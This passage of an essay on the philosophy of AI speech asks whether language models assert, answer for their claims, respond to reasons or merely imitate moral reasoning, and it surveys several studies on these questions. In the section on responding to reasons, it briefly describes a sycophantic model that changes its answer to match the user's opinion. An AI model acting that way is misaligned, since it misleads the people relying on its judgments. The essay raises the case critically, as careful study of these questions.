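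The researcher can still use the model's argument, but she has to commit to its claims herself. If the committee disputes the claim about turnout, she must defend or withdraw it, and she can't defend it just by citing the model. She should also check how strongly the model worded its claims. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that readers may build on an overstated claim as if it were established, while its source never has to answer for it.

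### Whether models make assertions

Some philosophers doubt that a model can even assert that voting should be compulsory. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
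3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge the way successful assertions do.
5. That takes the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day models can't make assertions.

The second step is likely to be the most controversial. Almotahari defends it by arguing that when one participant in a joint activity respects another, the other has a duty to return that respect. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology. But a user who closes the tab while a model is answering owes it nothing, so the model can't have had that kind of respect for her.

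But Almotahari suggests another possible explanation for the missing duty, which is that disrespect can't harm a model. If so, we might owe a model nothing even if it reliably gave weight to what the user wanted to know. Almotahari replies that a state which creates no duty is too unlike respect to play the same role. At that point the dispute is about what respect is, and none of model C's results bear on it.

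Defenders of the view that AI can make assertions point out that airport passengers seem to learn as much from a computer's announcement as from the same words spoken by an employee. Almotahari accepts that people can get knowledge from a machine, but suggests they may get it the way they do from a reliable clock, which indicates the time without telling anyone anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also compares chatbots to instruments, and treats their output as a kind of make-believe that can still inform us. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes a middle position in which chatbots are "proto-assertors".

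The clock comparison is of limited use to the researcher. We trust a clock because we can check it against other clocks. She could similarly check how often a model is right about past turnout, but she couldn't check its opinions about compulsory voting this way, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

### Memory, and a company that answers for its model

Memory across conversations would meet part of Muhammad's objection. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes conversation as building a record of who said what, and holds that a speaker owes the truth of a claim to the particular person who heard it. A product that remembered each user could keep such a record. The researcher could remind the model in March of a point it conceded in January, and expect it to stand by the concession or explain why not. Experimenters could test this by getting a model to withdraw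 a premise, then asking it weeks later about something that depends on that premise.

A record alone isn't enough, though, because somebody else can edit it. A person can deny a claim she never made, but a model that accepts a planted reply as its own is committed only to whatever the record contains.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that the people who deal with an asserter must also be able to sanction it, and that even models fine-tuned for correctness fail this condition. If a model has memory, users could trust it less after it misled them, but it isn't clear that the model would lose anything. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz raise a similar doubt, that a model which produces the words of an apology may not be the kind of agent that can take responsibility.

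A company could accept the sanction instead. This works well enough for claims the company endorses, such as its refund terms, but political opinions are different. Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions, so Anthropic is hardly vouching for compulsory voting if Claude endorses it when asked. The company could answer for a false turnout figure or a partisan slant, but it is unlikely to defend the opinion itself or to give it up after losing the argument.

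Löhr also rejects the idea that owners could stand in for their chatbots, arguing that we can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without treating the chatbot itself as responsible for what it says. We must then either deny that chatbots speak or broaden the notion of responsibility, and Löhr prefers to broaden it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical purposes. For example, a society could create an "individual" that people could sanction when an AI system breaks a contract. A model might then become answerable for its claims without any change in how it works.

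### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take a different approach in a 1998 book on moral responsibility, asking whether the process that produced an action would have responded to a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Suppose a hidden device would have forced a woman to vote yes if she had wavered, but she voted yes for her own reasons and the device never switched on. She could not have voted no, but the process that actually led to her vote was sensitive to reasons, which is what matters to Fischer and Ravizza.

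This account fits counterfactual tests of opinions well. Suppose a tester writes 40 versions of the question in which the case against compulsory voting is overwhelming. A model that changed its verdict in only one would be weakly responsive to reasons, and one that changed it in all 40 would be strongly responsive. Fischer and Ravizza choose a standard in between, in which the process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern but need act on them in only at least one possible case. This makes sense for blame, since a weak-willed person who knows better is still responsible. It is too lenient for someone relying on an opinion, who needs the verdict to change whenever the reasons require it.

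Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current reasoning models already meet the weak standard. Model C would far exceed it. Experimenters can also hold the process fixed more exactly than they could with a person, by running the same model again with one sentence changed, but they still have to decide what counts as the same process. A model with its reasoning switched off, or with a user's politics in the prompt, may produce its answer through a different process. If it does, passing the tests in one setting doesn't show that it would pass them in the other.

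The definition must also be limited to reasons. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) defines reason-responsiveness as the ability to adjust behaviour to new information or reasons for action. A sycophantic model that changes its answer to match the user's opinion would arguably qualify, because that opinion is new information.

Critics say that even the right pattern of behaviour isn't enough. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model only maps inputs to probable outputs, so reasons don't guide what it says and it doesn't own its outputs as commitments. The objection about ownership is serious, because Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own. I find the one about mapping weaker, since a complete physical description of a brain might also leave out reasons, and we would still want to know whether the brain's process was sensitive to them.

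*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) raises a more specific problem. To act for a reason, a thinker must have some relation to it, probably one at least as strong as belief. If a model's beliefs are stored in its weights, then telling it in a chat that voters resemble non-voters doesn't change what it believes, because the chat doesn't change the weights. But the sentence does change the model's internal activity, and through that the verdict. Whether this temporary state counts as a belief depends partly on how we define "belief".

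If an opinion passes by this standard, the researcher can do more than borrow its argument. She can tell the model that her country has just introduced weekend voting and ask again. If the verdict changes, she has some evidence that weekend voting matters to the argument the model gave. She should be more careful with facts unlike any that the tester varied.

### Judging an explanation by its content

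Perhaps these tests are too demanding. When a senator supports compulsory voting, people ask for her argument and judge whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. They don't ask what happened in her brain when she decided. If explaining an opinion only means giving an argument that can be judged this way, a model can do it as well as a person, and its inner workings don't matter.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested models by a standard of this kind. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. For each rationale, a judge model identified the type of argument and applied the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. Two judge models then scored whether the premises were acceptable, relevant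 and sufficient for the conclusion.

Overall, 18.2% of the defences failed on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. Under questioning, models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of cases. Much more often, they hedged a claim they had first stated flatly. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can't distinguish evasion from a sensible concession, so Claude's high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean it argued badly.

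The method also works on the reasoning that models write before a verdict. Each model that could be tested this way switched argument types between its reasoning and the answer it showed the user in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the answers. Samway's team found a shift in the same direction in the self-driving-car dilemmas. Someone who cares only about content has no reason to mind the switch, as long as the second argument is sound.

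People object when someone gives a reason other than the one they acted on. If a loan officer rejects applicants because of their religion but cites their debts, we would object even if the debts were a good reason to refuse. A faithful explanation doesn't have to describe neurons, and a counterfactual test can check whether an explanation is faithful without looking inside the model or the loan officer.

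The content view suits the researcher if she checks the argument and adopts it, but then she can't cite the model's endorsement as further evidence for compulsory voting, because the model might have defended voluntary voting just as well. Henselmans and colleagues could test for this by having each model also defend the verdict it rejected, under the same questioning.

### The facsimile problem

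In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model might give appropriate answers by imitating how people talk about morality. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling this imitation from competence the facsimile problem.

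Model C's results don't rule out imitation. Its training text probably contains debates about compulsory voting in which a reasonable person concedes a good point and dismisses a bad one. The model could have learned to sound like such a person at every step, including when they change their mind.

The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, described its proposals to the UAB Reporter (2026). Models have been trained on most existing moral test questions and the commentary on them, so testers need unfamiliar cases to detect a model that is only imitating moral reasoning. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the example of a father who donates sperm to help his son have a child. The son would also be the child's biological half-brother, so the case looks like incest, but the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply. A model that condemned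 it as incest would be reacting to the resemblance.

Other tests would look for positive signs of competence. A tester would write many versions of a case, changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond only to the changes that matter, however the case is worded or formatted. The authors add that some answers legitimately vary between cultures, and that no test design will remove this problem.

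An unfamiliar case about voting might describe a country that draws 10,000 citizens by lot, requires them to vote and excuses everyone else. A random sample of that size already resembles the population closely, so the argument from representation gives hardly any support for extending the duty to everyone. A model repeating the usual case for compulsory voting would recommend extending it anyway, because turnout is tiny.

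Existing results are mixed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) made morally irrelevant changes to 1,000 cases and found that the moral features eight models identified stayed much the same in content. The paper cautions that such tests are better at detecting failure than at certifying success. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that several models did worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the moral features. Few researchers had looked for this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used prepared scenarios that already highlight what is morally relevant.

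Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results disconfirm the strong form of the problem for their dilemmas, because mere pattern-matching should have failed under critical questions. But that expectation holds only for crude imitation. The dilemmas came from a benchmark published in 2023, and the critical questions are standard ones, so a model could have learned how people usually answer them.

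A more general reply is that a system which copes with endless new cases can't be copying stored answers. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes this precise with a measure called intelligence density:

$$I = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}$$

Here *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and *C* is the length in bits of a full description of the system. In Choi's terms, a system knows a subject if *N* can keep growing while *C* stays fixed. A table with one stored reply for every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table's density would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, because *C* grows with every reply it stores.

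This rules out the idea that a model merely looks up its replies. It doesn't show whether the model has generalised an ability to judge reasons or only the manner of a thoughtful debater. Choi's argument about meaning also applies only to subjects where someone can specify the correct answer, and nobody can do that for compulsory voting. Until model C has passed tests on unfamiliar cases too, the researcher has grounds to rely on it for questions like those in the tests, but much weaker grounds to rely on it for a proposal that nobody has debated before.

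### What further experiments could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments could show whether model C gets the lottery case right, whether a concession lasts a month in a product with memory, and whether the model defends the opposite verdict equally well. Researchers could also alter the internal activity that represents a fact about voters to see whether that fact drives the verdict. Bad results would weaken the claim that the model responds to reasons, and good results would make imitation a less plausible explanation.

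Other disagreements would remain whatever the results. Schlangen (2025) sets out two arguments from the premise that assertion requires personhood, one that models don't assert because they aren't persons, and the other that they are persons because they do assert. Both arguments are valid, and two people who agreed about everything model C does could still accept different ones. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists theories that define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it, and suggests that philosophers could construct a notion of assertion that fits machines.

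The choice between such definitions can matter in practice. If the committee's rules require someone to answer for every recommendation, the researcher can't name model C as the one responsible, however well it did on the tests.
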